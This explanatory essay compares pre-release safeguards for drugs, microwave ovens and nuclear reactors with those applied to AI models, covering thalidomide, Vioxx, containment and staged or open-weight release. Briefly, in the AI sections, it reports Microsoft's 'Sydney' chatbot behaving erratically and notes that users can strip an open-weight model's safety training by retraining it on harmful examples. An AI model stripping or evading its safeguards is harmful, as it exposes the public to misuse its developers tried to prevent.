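# Safeguards Before Release: How Earlier Technologies Were Limited and Monitored, and How AI Compares

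## What counts as a safeguard before release

A pre-release safeguard is any test, limit or monitoring arrangement that a developer or public authority puts in place before a technology reaches its ordinary users. Examples include clinical trials of a new drug and test flights of a new airliner. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests, and sometimes hold them back or give them to a few customers first. Several governments also run their own tests. Do these developers and governments do more before release than others did for earlier technologies, less, or about the same?

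Release here means the point at which people outside the developer and its chosen testers can use the technology. This definition fits AI awkwardly, because a company can use a model internally long before any customer sees it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

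### The forms a safeguard can take

| Form | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Nobody may sell the product until an authority has said yes | A new restaurant cannot serve wine until the licensing board grants a licence |
| Premarket notification | The seller must tell the authority before sale; the authority may object but need not say yes | Organisers of a street march give the police the date and route, and go ahead unless the police object |
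| Self-certification | The maker itself declares that the product meets the standard | The manufacturer of a microwave oven certifies that it leaks too little radiation to hurt anyone |
| Built-in constraint | A feature of the product refuses, limits or records certain uses | The same oven cuts out when someone opens the door |
| Containment | Physical, biological or digital barriers keep a hazard inside the place where people study or run it | Shielded walls around a hospital X-ray machine |
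| Moratorium | An agreed or ordered halt to a kind of work until conditions are met | A town closes its beach until the water samples come back clean |
| Staged release | Successively larger groups get access while the developer watches for harm | A phone maker sends an update to a small share of handsets first |
| Post-release monitoring | Someone watches use and effects after release, with some power to restrict or withdraw the product | A car maker recalls a model after reports of failing brakes |

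The table includes post-release monitoring because someone has to arrange it before release. A car maker, for example, would struggle to recall its cars if it had kept no record of who bought them.

Most products, such as microwave ovens, carry several of these safeguards at once. According to *Microwave Ovens*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, a federal standard limits leakage to 5 milliwatts per square centimetre, about two inches from the oven's surface, for as long as the oven lasts. Two independent interlocks stop the microwaves the moment the door opens, and a monitoring system stops the oven if either interlock fails. Under the rule in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), the oven must then remain unusable until someone repairs it.

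In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own microwave ovens meet the federal standard. They also send the FDA reports on the oven's radiation safety features and their quality control. The FDA replies with a letter that acknowledges receipt and lists the file numbers but does not approve the oven. The arrangement is still not weak, because the FDA wrote the standard and enforces it, and the interlocks work whether or not the user has read the manual. It is hard to judge a safeguard by its form without also knowing who set the standard, who checks, and who can refuse.

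### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing matters comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects and be able to change it, but they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. While a technology is young, they could change it easily but cannot yet tell what is wrong with it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

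Collingridge illustrated this with the motor car, an example Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Now the harms are well known, but cars are hard to change because other technologies have come to depend on them and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, stresses that the process is also political, because by the time a technology's harm is clear, some people have an interest in keeping it as it is.

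Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict a technology's effects early, so he emphasized a property he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and they can soon undo it. As Genus and Stirling explain, he also described the technologies that lack this property. They take a long time to build, come in large units, require a lot of capital and need special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

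Croy objected that the advice to choose the correctable path gives no guidance in a particular case unless people have some ability to predict. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor the air for it. Croy's answer was that people are never wholly ignorant or fully informed, so their ability to predict is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908, because so much about cars was already familiar.

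The record since 1980 supports Croy's softer version. Parson argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. Some new technologies caused harm in familiar ways, as when a new factory process gives off a pollutant that chemists already understand. Others, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, were poorly understood but tightly controlled, because a few competent organisations ran the equipment and engineers could build in many layers of backup. In scientific research, funders can stop paying for an experiment while experts argue about it.

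Parson identifies three kinds of difficult cases: technologies whose mechanism of harm had yet to be discovered, technologies whose harm depended mostly on how people chose to use them, and technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. He includes artificial intelligence in the third group. If he is right, safeguards before release should work best against dangers that resemble known ones, and testers of a general-purpose system start at a disadvantage.

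There is some evidence of that handicap in two AI products whose tests did not resemble their later use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

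The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same problem for policymakers, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules introduced too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

### How an AI model reaches its users

How serious the dilemma is for AI depends on how a developer releases a model. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, developers feed it enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model by alternating further training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Before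 offering it to users, they usually connect it to other software, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

A developer can offer the finished model as a hosted service. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or from other software through a programming interface. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.

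The developer of a hosted model can decide who gets access, watch for abuse, and withdraw or repair the model for everybody at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the developer loses all of these controls once the weights are public. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them afterward. Corrections reach only users who choose to install them. The downloaded copy keeps its safety training, but a user can undo it by training the model further on a small number of harmful examples, and can then pass the altered version on to people who lack the skill to make it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders, nobody can reverse them, and the safeguards are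 fairly easy to remove.

The contrast is a little less clear in practice. Tse and colleagues concede that some hosted services let customers retrain the model in ways that override its safeguards, and that a provider sees only a narrow part of what its customers do with the answers. Open weights also have benefits, since outside researchers can inspect the model and defenders can run it on their own machines. Few people, moreover, have the computing power to retrain the largest models.

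In Collingridge's terms, though, a hosted model is fairly corrigible, at least until so many businesses depend on it that it becomes hard to switch off. Publishing weights is close to the opposite, so safety depends almost entirely on what the developer did beforehand. A developer can still stage the release of an open-weight model up to the last step, which is irreversible. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners tried it first in controlled settings, wider access to a hosted version followed, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped to write the framework that cites this example, so the account is the company's own.

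### Three meanings of "unusual"

People who call the effort before AI's release unusual may mean that it starts early, which is best judged by whether the first safeguard came before or after the first serious harm. They may instead mean that it takes an unusual amount of money, staff and months of delay. A lawyer is more likely to ask about authority, meaning whether anybody outside the company can stop the release, and under what law.

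A safeguard can be judged by how early it starts, how much effort goes into it, and whether it can stop a release. People switch between these measures without noticing, even though they can give different answers. A company might begin testing years before launch and spend heavily on it, yet remain free to ignore the findings. A licensing clerk might review an application for only twenty minutes but have full power to reject it. The company's safeguard is stricter by the first two measures, and the clerk's is stricter by the third.

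AI developers already do a good deal of work on safeguards, much of it concerning harms that have not yet happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking the capabilities it measures in a model to the safeguards it says it will apply. Managing AI's risks remains largely voluntary, though a small number of legal regimes are beginning to turn some of the practices into requirements. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI, which would give a regulator authority over whether a model is released. The size of developers' efforts is hard to judge from outside because they disclose so little about how they evaluate and safeguard their models.

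Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that strong limits already govern the use of AI where mistakes have serious consequences, citing the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. In their view, the checkpoint that counts often comes before a particular use of a model, well after the model's own release. A comparison limited to the day of release would miss those controls. It would also be wrong to count them as safeguards on a general chatbot, which people can ask about their symptoms even though no regulator has reviewed it as a medical device.

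### Choosing the precedents

Arguments about AI rely heavily on history, and their conclusions depend largely on which examples they use. Tom Wheeler, in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, begins with a vicar who wanted to root out printing and an Ohio school board that called the steam railway a device of Satan. He then notes that governments regulated the effects of railways and telegraphs, such as rates, worker safety and fair access, but not the tracks and wires. He concludes that regulators should likewise address AI's effects and leave the technology itself alone. His point may well be sound for railways and telegraphs, but someone who started from nuclear reactors would have drawn a different lesson, because regulators worry about the reactor equipment itself.

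Famous successes also mislead. People remember the cases in which scientists or officials saw a danger coming and acted, partly because these cases make good stories. A collection of them cannot show whether early safeguards are unusual, because it leaves out all the technologies that reached the market without any. To show whether safeguards work, it would also need cases in which they failed and cases in which nobody tried them. Technologies that safeguards stopped are likely to be missing too, which would hide a large part of the downside of caution.

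Parson counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes but warns that a low death toll does not prove good management when the feared accident is rare and enormous, since a few decades may be too short to tell. He is even more doubtful about research that some experts feared could end in catastrophe. Scientists assessed the risk and went ahead, and nothing terrible happened, but this is equally consistent with good judgment and with luck after a mostly ritual assessment.

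Parson's answer is to set hard cases, such as urban smog and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, beside the successes. In both cases, people worked out how the product caused harm only after it was in wide use, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. A comparison for AI needs such cases as much as it needs drugs and reactors, with the same facts about each: when the first safeguard came relative to the first serious harm, who could stop a release, who had to prove what, what anyone monitored afterwards, what the safeguard cost, and whether it worked.

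## New drugs: from notification to proof before sale

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from selling a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Congress established this rule in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a medicine had killed or maimed people.

### The elixir and the 1938 Act

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had been giving safely as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then shipped it all over the country. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had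 already reported that diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze, was dangerous. It destroys the kidneys. Many of the people who died were children with sore throats, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the death toll at 105.

Selling an untested poison was legal. The FDA could act only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none. If Massengill had sold it as a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and with local officials they recovered all of the 240 gallons except about six, which caused all the deaths.

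A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. It passed after the poisonings, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Section 505 of the new law (U.S. Congress, 1938) required a company to file an application with full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government postponed that date, to no later than 180 days after filing. Officials had to refuse a drug if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that it was safe.

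This was a strict form of premarket notification. The company had to supply the evidence that a drug was safe, so officials could object without proving that it was dangerous.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The 60-day deadline worried the people who worked under it. In an account published by the FDA, the physician and pharmacologist Frances Kelsey recalled a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, and a story that one drug had been allowed through because somebody forgot. When she joined the agency in August 1960, about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, several of them half-time. Her supervisors soon assigned her the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

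The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati had applied to sell the drug in the United States. Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application. Kelsey thought many of its about thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that such a letter restarted the 60 days without approving or rejecting the drug. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found more deficiencies.

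Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell had not mentioned this effect, although doctors in Europe had already recognised it. Germany later made the drug prescription-only, mainly because of this nerve damage. Kelsey then asked about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that newborn babies could not break down certain drugs as adults could. If thalidomide damaged an adult's nerves within a few months, it might do worse to a fetus exposed for nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy, and it offered to put a warning on the label but would not run a proper study.

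Merrell pressed Kelsey hard, telling her it wanted thalidomide in pharmacies before Christmas, its best season for sedatives. In September 1961 the company brought its own investigators to a meeting to argue for approval. The criticism of the FDA stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data to answer.

On 30 November 1961 Merrell phoned to report that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide after reports of birth defects. Merrell did not withdraw its own application until March 1962, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

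Kelsey admitted that she was very surprised to learn that thalidomide caused missing limbs. She described her objections as largely theoretical. She had seen no evidence that the drug was safe, and because the company had the burden of proof, that was enough to hold the drug back. The delay lasted just long enough for evidence of harm to arrive from Europe, where people had unknowingly been the test subjects. If the reviewer had been more trusting, or had forgotten to send a letter, Merrell could have been selling thalidomide by the end of 1960.

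### The patients who received it anyway

Thalidomide still reached Americans, because the 1938 Act exempted drugs meant solely for investigation by qualified experts. The Act did not limit the number of experts. Merrell gave the FDA a list of thirty or forty investigators, but it had supplied more than 1,000 doctors, who gave the tablets to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. The company's salesmen told doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. In effect, Merrell was advertising the drug under the name of research. Many patients did not know they were taking an unapproved drug.

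Recovering the drug took months. In December 1961 Merrell sent its first warning only to the investigators on the short list, and the rest heard in March. The FDA obtained the full list in April and began visiting the doctors one by one. It eventually counted about 17 affected children born in the United States, roughly half of them to mothers who had got the drug abroad. Kelsey doubted that there were many more, but nobody could count the pregnancies that had ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

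### The 1962 amendments

News of the recall ended a years-long dispute in Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about money. He and his witnesses complained that companies made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results, and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that Congress dropped his price controls but kept the demand for proof that a drug works. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which the FDA had kept off the market under the old safety rule. The new rules on human trials were a much more direct response to the thalidomide case.

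| | Before 1938 | From 1938 | From 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker had to show before sale | Nothing | The drug was safe for its proposed use | The drug was safe and it worked |
| If the regulator did nothing | The maker could sell | The maker could sell after 60 days | The maker could not sell |
| Trials in people | No federal permission needed | Exempt if qualified experts ran them | Animal results to the FDA first, written commitments from investigators, and patients' consent |
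| After sale | The FDA could seize mislabelled or adulterated drugs | The government could suspend a drug after a hearing | Makers had to report new evidence, and the government could suspend a drug at once if the danger was imminent |

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* gave the government 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing. If officials missed the deadline, the drug still could not go on sale. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) described this as a change from applications taking effect automatically to requiring "affirmative approval". People who want an equivalent agency for AI are usually asking for this power to keep a product off the market until the agency approves it. The law also required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including trials in patients.

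The consent clause was a late addition by Senator Jacob Javits. It required investigators to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their agreement, with a broad exception for cases where investigators judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests.

Congress also applied the standard to drugs already on the market. During the 1960s, government contractors re-examined drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024). The backlog was large because companies had filed some 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. The FDA reports that over the following decades, thousands of prescription products left the market or had their labels changed.

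### From animal tests to the label

A company today starts with laboratory and animal studies. In the basic method Kelsey described, researchers give groups of animals single doses of different sizes to find the one that kills half of them, then give smaller doses over a long period to see which organs are harmed. Animal results can be misleading, however. Thalidomide looked harmless in animals, at least partly because they absorbed so little of it.

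To test the drug in people, the company files an investigational new drug application with its animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects, so this step is still a form of notification, although an independent ethics committee must also approve the study. The trials run in three phases, each larger than the one before.

In 2016, the economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen published much-cited estimates of how many drugs pass each stage of testing. They studied 106 drugs from ten companies and used wider data on success rates.

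| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 60% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work in a larger controlled comparison, and what else does it do? | 62% |
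| FDA review | No new trial as a rule | Do the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use? | 90% |

Out of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 60 reach phase 2, 21 reach phase 3 and 13 reach the FDA, which approves 12. Most of the drugs that fail are dropped long before the FDA decides. Companies drop drugs that do not work or look unlikely to sell, as well as those that seem dangerous, so these figures do not show how many harmful drugs the system has caught.

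The FDA first checks, over 60 days, that an application for a new active ingredient is complete. It then aims to finish a standard review in ten months, or six for a drug it considers a priority. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about the size of a city telephone directory. Kelsey later saw applications of 150 to 200 volumes.

The review also determines the drug's label, which states the approved uses, doses and warnings. The company may promote the drug only for the approved uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others. A drug tested on one kind of patient can therefore be given to very different patients, and the FDA has limited power to control this.

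DiMasi and his colleagues put the average time from the first human trial to approval at about eight years. They estimated that companies spend about $1.4 billion per approved drug before its first sale, including money lost on failures, and that human trials account for nearly 70 percent of this. Adding the returns investors could have earned elsewhere during the wait brings the total to $2.6 billion. Their data came from the companies and are confidential. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public financial filings to estimate a median of about $1 billion, also counting those forgone returns.

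### Does the delay cost more than it saves?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attack on the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The fall might have had other causes, so Peltzman built a model of how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. In simplified form it was:

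*n = a + bX + cP − kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold and *P* measures spending on doctors' services, both from around two years earlier. *N* is the number of new drugs already introduced. In the model, companies want more drugs on sale when the market is bigger, but need fewer new ones when they already have more. Peltzman estimated the constants from data for 1948 to 1962, then used later market figures to predict about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. That was about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole gap to the law.

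Peltzman next estimated what patients had lost. Economists measure the benefit of a product by how much more buyers would have paid for it than they did. On this measure, the benefits lost on effective drugs that never appeared greatly exceeded the money saved on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

The decline had begun before the law. New drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed, and some researchers suspected that the easy discoveries were running out. Peltzman replied that his model accounted for almost all of the earlier fall. He also compared the United States with Britain, using figures from William Wardell. In 1960–61 Americans got 1.13 times as many new drugs as the British, but in 1966–71 they got only about half as many. If easy discoveries had been running out, both countries should have been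 affected. This comparison is more convincing than the model, which rests on only fifteen years of data and is used to predict eight more.

However, Peltzman set drug safety aside in the article, so his "tax" does not count any injuries that the new trial rules prevented. Counting new chemicals also gives a minor sedative the same weight as a major advance, although he tried to correct for that in his estimate of benefits. His evidence supports the view that the law slowed the arrival of new drugs, but it cannot show whether the law did more harm than good.

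Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, wrote that this kind of accounting met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. This may be partly because the parents of a child harmed by an approved drug can testify before Congress, while people who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it would have saved them. Mulligan (2022) adds that delay can also be dangerous because people who cannot get a new treatment may turn to remedies that nobody has had to test.

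Congress eventually addressed the delay while still requiring proof. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions.

### What trials miss

Even a large trial includes far fewer people than may later take the drug. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Among ten million users, that would mean 10,000 injuries. A small increase in the risk of something common, such as a heart attack, is even harder to detect, because doctors expect to see some heart attacks anyway.

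The standard example is Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 patients published the next year found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but the trial could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group.

The answer came from a trial of about 2,600 people testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Forty-six of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo, and the difference became clear only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.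 The estimate is uncertain because they applied the risks seen in trials to a much larger population, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the toll of the 1937 elixir.

The size of the trials before approval was only part of the problem with Vioxx. The first warning appeared a year after the drug went on sale, and Merck and the FDA spent the next four years interpreting it while patients kept taking the drug. Merck, rather than the FDA, eventually stopped the sales. Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA more power to order studies after approval and to require special safety programmes for risky drugs.

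### Selling a dangerous drug under watch

Companies had already been running such programmes for particular drugs, including thalidomide. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, although it knew that a single capsule taken early in pregnancy could cause severe birth defects. Ordinary labels and leaflets offered little protection against such a mistake, so Celgene, the manufacturer, set up a closed system before it began selling the drug.

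Only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, only registered pharmacies could dispense it, and every patient had to register. A woman who could become pregnant needed a negative pregnancy test before she started, further tests during treatment, and two forms of contraception. Men had to use condoms in case the drug passed into semen. Pharmacies dispensed no more than 28 days' supply at a time, and patients had to return to the doctor for a new prescription before getting more.

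Celgene's task with thalidomide was easier than the one researchers faced with Vioxx, whose harm had not been established before sale. Thalidomide's harm was already well known, and Celgene could say exactly who was at risk and when. Even so, registering patients could not stop them from sharing capsules or skipping contraception between tests. Dispensing only a short supply at a time limited how much thalidomide patients had at home, but a single capsule could be enough to cause birth defects.

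Celgene had borrowed from an earlier scheme for clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia that has not responded to other medicines. Clozapine can cause a fall in white blood cells that leaves the patient open to fatal infections. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a programme, and pharmacists could not dispense the drug until the doctor had reported the patient's blood count.

The FDA removed that programme on 13 June 2025, after beginning a full re-evaluation in 2023. The FDA's *Information on Clozapine* describes studies the agency funded to see how patients fared and whether doctors did the tests, using 20 years of data from different health systems. In November 2024 the agency's advisers voted 14 to 1 to end key parts of the programme, as Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) reported.

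According to the FDA (2025), the risk is highest in the first 18 weeks of treatment and never reaches zero. But doctors understood it much better than when the drug was approved in 1989, and patients and carers told the advisers that the paperwork sometimes kept people from getting their medicine. The FDA concluded that a strong warning on the label would now be enough. It still tells doctors to test their patients' blood, but pharmacists no longer have to see a result before dispensing the drug.

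## Nuclear reactors: safety rules written before the first commercial plant

Safety rules for reactors came much earlier in the technology's life than the main American drug laws did. A government committee began to review reactor hazards in June 1947, ten years before Shippingport, the first large American nuclear power station, started up. The worst accident at an American commercial plant happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some people want to govern AI in a similar way. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) cites a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

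### Trials on paper

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the federal government could own reactors. It ran them through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose main job was to make nuclear weapons. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, to advise it on the dangers of its own reactors.

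The committee worried that radioactive material might escape from a reactor. A reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, but splitting uranium atoms leaves behind fission products, many of them highly radioactive. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller calculated that a day after shutting down, a reactor that had been producing 250 megawatts of heat would still contain as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. Fission products also keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that has shut down can still melt if it loses its cooling.

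Teller thought engineers could not learn reactor safety by trial and error, the way they had with cars and aeroplanes. A mistake in an aeroplane's design might kill 150 people, but a large radioactive release from a reactor could endanger a whole city. He concluded that "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to include equipment to prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse accident that was still plausible. If they succeeded, they told the designers the analysis was inadequate.

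The committee's first engineer objected that safeguards should come from experience, not theory, and resigned after one meeting. The others had little choice but to rely on theory, since there was hardly any experience to use. From 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report on each planned reactor. It covered the reactor's known dangers, the calculations behind the safety equipment, the local weather, drainage and earthquake risk, the number of people nearby, and how much radioactivity might escape if the equipment failed.

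In the mid-1950s McCullough and his co-authors wrote that no runaway reactor had yet killed anybody, and that this luck could not last indefinitely. It ended in January 1961, more than thirteen years after the safeguards were introduced, when a small Army reactor at a remote site in Idaho went out of control and killed its three operators.

### A formula for empty land

By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor needed around it. It assumed an accident in which half the fission products escaped in a cloud, because the early government reactors had no sealed building to hold them in. After allowing for the weather and the time needed to evacuate, it placed the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose of radiation. The formula was:

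*R = 0.01 × √P*

Here *R* is the radius of the empty zone in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The square root fits a simple model in which the radiation dose rises in proportion to the reactor's heat output and falls with the square of the distance.

A 230-megawatt plant produces 230,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 230,000 is about 480, so the radius is 4.8 miles.

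| Thermal power | Radius of the empty zone | Land inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 230 megawatts | 4.8 miles | 72 square miles |
| 3,000 megawatts | 17.3 miles | 942 square miles |

The largest of these, typical of a big modern power station, would need almost as much land as Rhode Island. The committee also wanted no large town or major industry in a "hazard area" beyond the boundary, though people could live there.

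Such a rule excluded sites near cities, where electricity companies wanted to build because transmission lines cost money and a plant far from its customers might not be profitable. The AEC also had doubts about how much distance improved safety. *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii*, a letter to its chairman answering a question raised in 1958, cautioned that an empty zone seldom provided complete safety. The zone reduced the danger to people at its boundary and gave the authorities some time to move them.

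### Containment buildings replace distance

Engineers were able to build reactors closer to cities by enclosing them in strong, nearly airtight shells. If a pipe burst and the fuel melted, the steam and fission products would stay inside the building. General Electric's designers set the precedent in the early 1950s with a large steel shell around a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. Shippingport also had a containment building, as did nearly every American power reactor designed after it.

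By 1956 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, expected containment to replace or supplement isolation. That year the agency approved construction of the Indian Point plant, with double containment, 24 miles from New York City. The agency had no formula for how much distance a given containment building could replace, so its experts judged each case separately.

Elk River, a small plant planned near a growing Minnesota town, showed how difficult this was. In 1958 the company calculated that after a complete meltdown, a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive a radiation dose of 4,800 rems to the thyroid, the gland in the neck that absorbs radioactive iodine. The AEC's staff and its safety committee both thought the figure too high. Clifford Beck, who headed the staff's hazards branch, said later that year that he would worry about anyone receiving more than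 200 rems. The committee still accepted the site, on condition that the building met its specified leakage rate and the company acquired more land. It acknowledged that it was relaxing its earlier practice.

In April 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1962) published criteria for reactor sites. Applicants had to calculate the size of an area under the owner's control and of a surrounding zone with few residents, as well as the distance to the nearest densely populated centre. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, found that these criteria gave no effective guidance on building near major cities. Its staff set numerical values in 1975.

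The shift from distance to containment buildings made public safety depend much more on the quality of the engineering. Distance protects people even when engineers have misjudged the accident, but a containment building protects them only if it holds.

### Defence in depth and the design basis accident

The engineers' answer was to avoid relying on any single barrier. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) describes defence in depth, a term borrowed from military strategy, as the use of several independent layers of protection. It compares this approach to a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine. Engines of different types are safer still, because the same fault is less likely to stop them all.

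The approach goes back to the wartime reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The NRC's *Defense in Depth* describes Hanford's sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, trained operators, backup cooling, and a "last ditch" shutdown device that would wreck the reactor to save the people running it. After the war, AEC committees sorted protections into features that made a reactor naturally stable, physical barriers such as containment buildings, and active systems that shut the reactor down and cooled it. Experts disagreed about which mattered most.

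Designers still had to decide how bad an accident the layers should withstand. The committee had begun with the worst accident anyone could imagine. By the late 1950s reviewers spoke of the "maximum credible accident", and later of design basis accidents. A design basis accident is a specified failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, that a plant must survive without releasing more than a permitted amount of radioactivity. An engineer can calculate how much emergency cooling a burst pipe requires, whereas "the worst imaginable accident" has no obvious limit. But somebody must decide which accidents are credible, and the plant may have little protection against the rest.

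### What an applicant had to show

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors but required two approvals, one before construction and one before operation.

To get a construction permit, a company had to submit its hazards report and show that it had the skill and money to build and run the plant. Members of Congress feared that a company short of money would take shortcuts. The AEC could issue a provisional permit for an incomplete design if the company provided enough information for "reasonable assurance" that it could build the plant without undue risk to the public and would supply the missing details later.

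The company needed an operating licence before it could load fuel and start the reactor. To get one, it had to show that it had built the plant according to the permit and any approved changes, and it had to settle the remaining safety questions.

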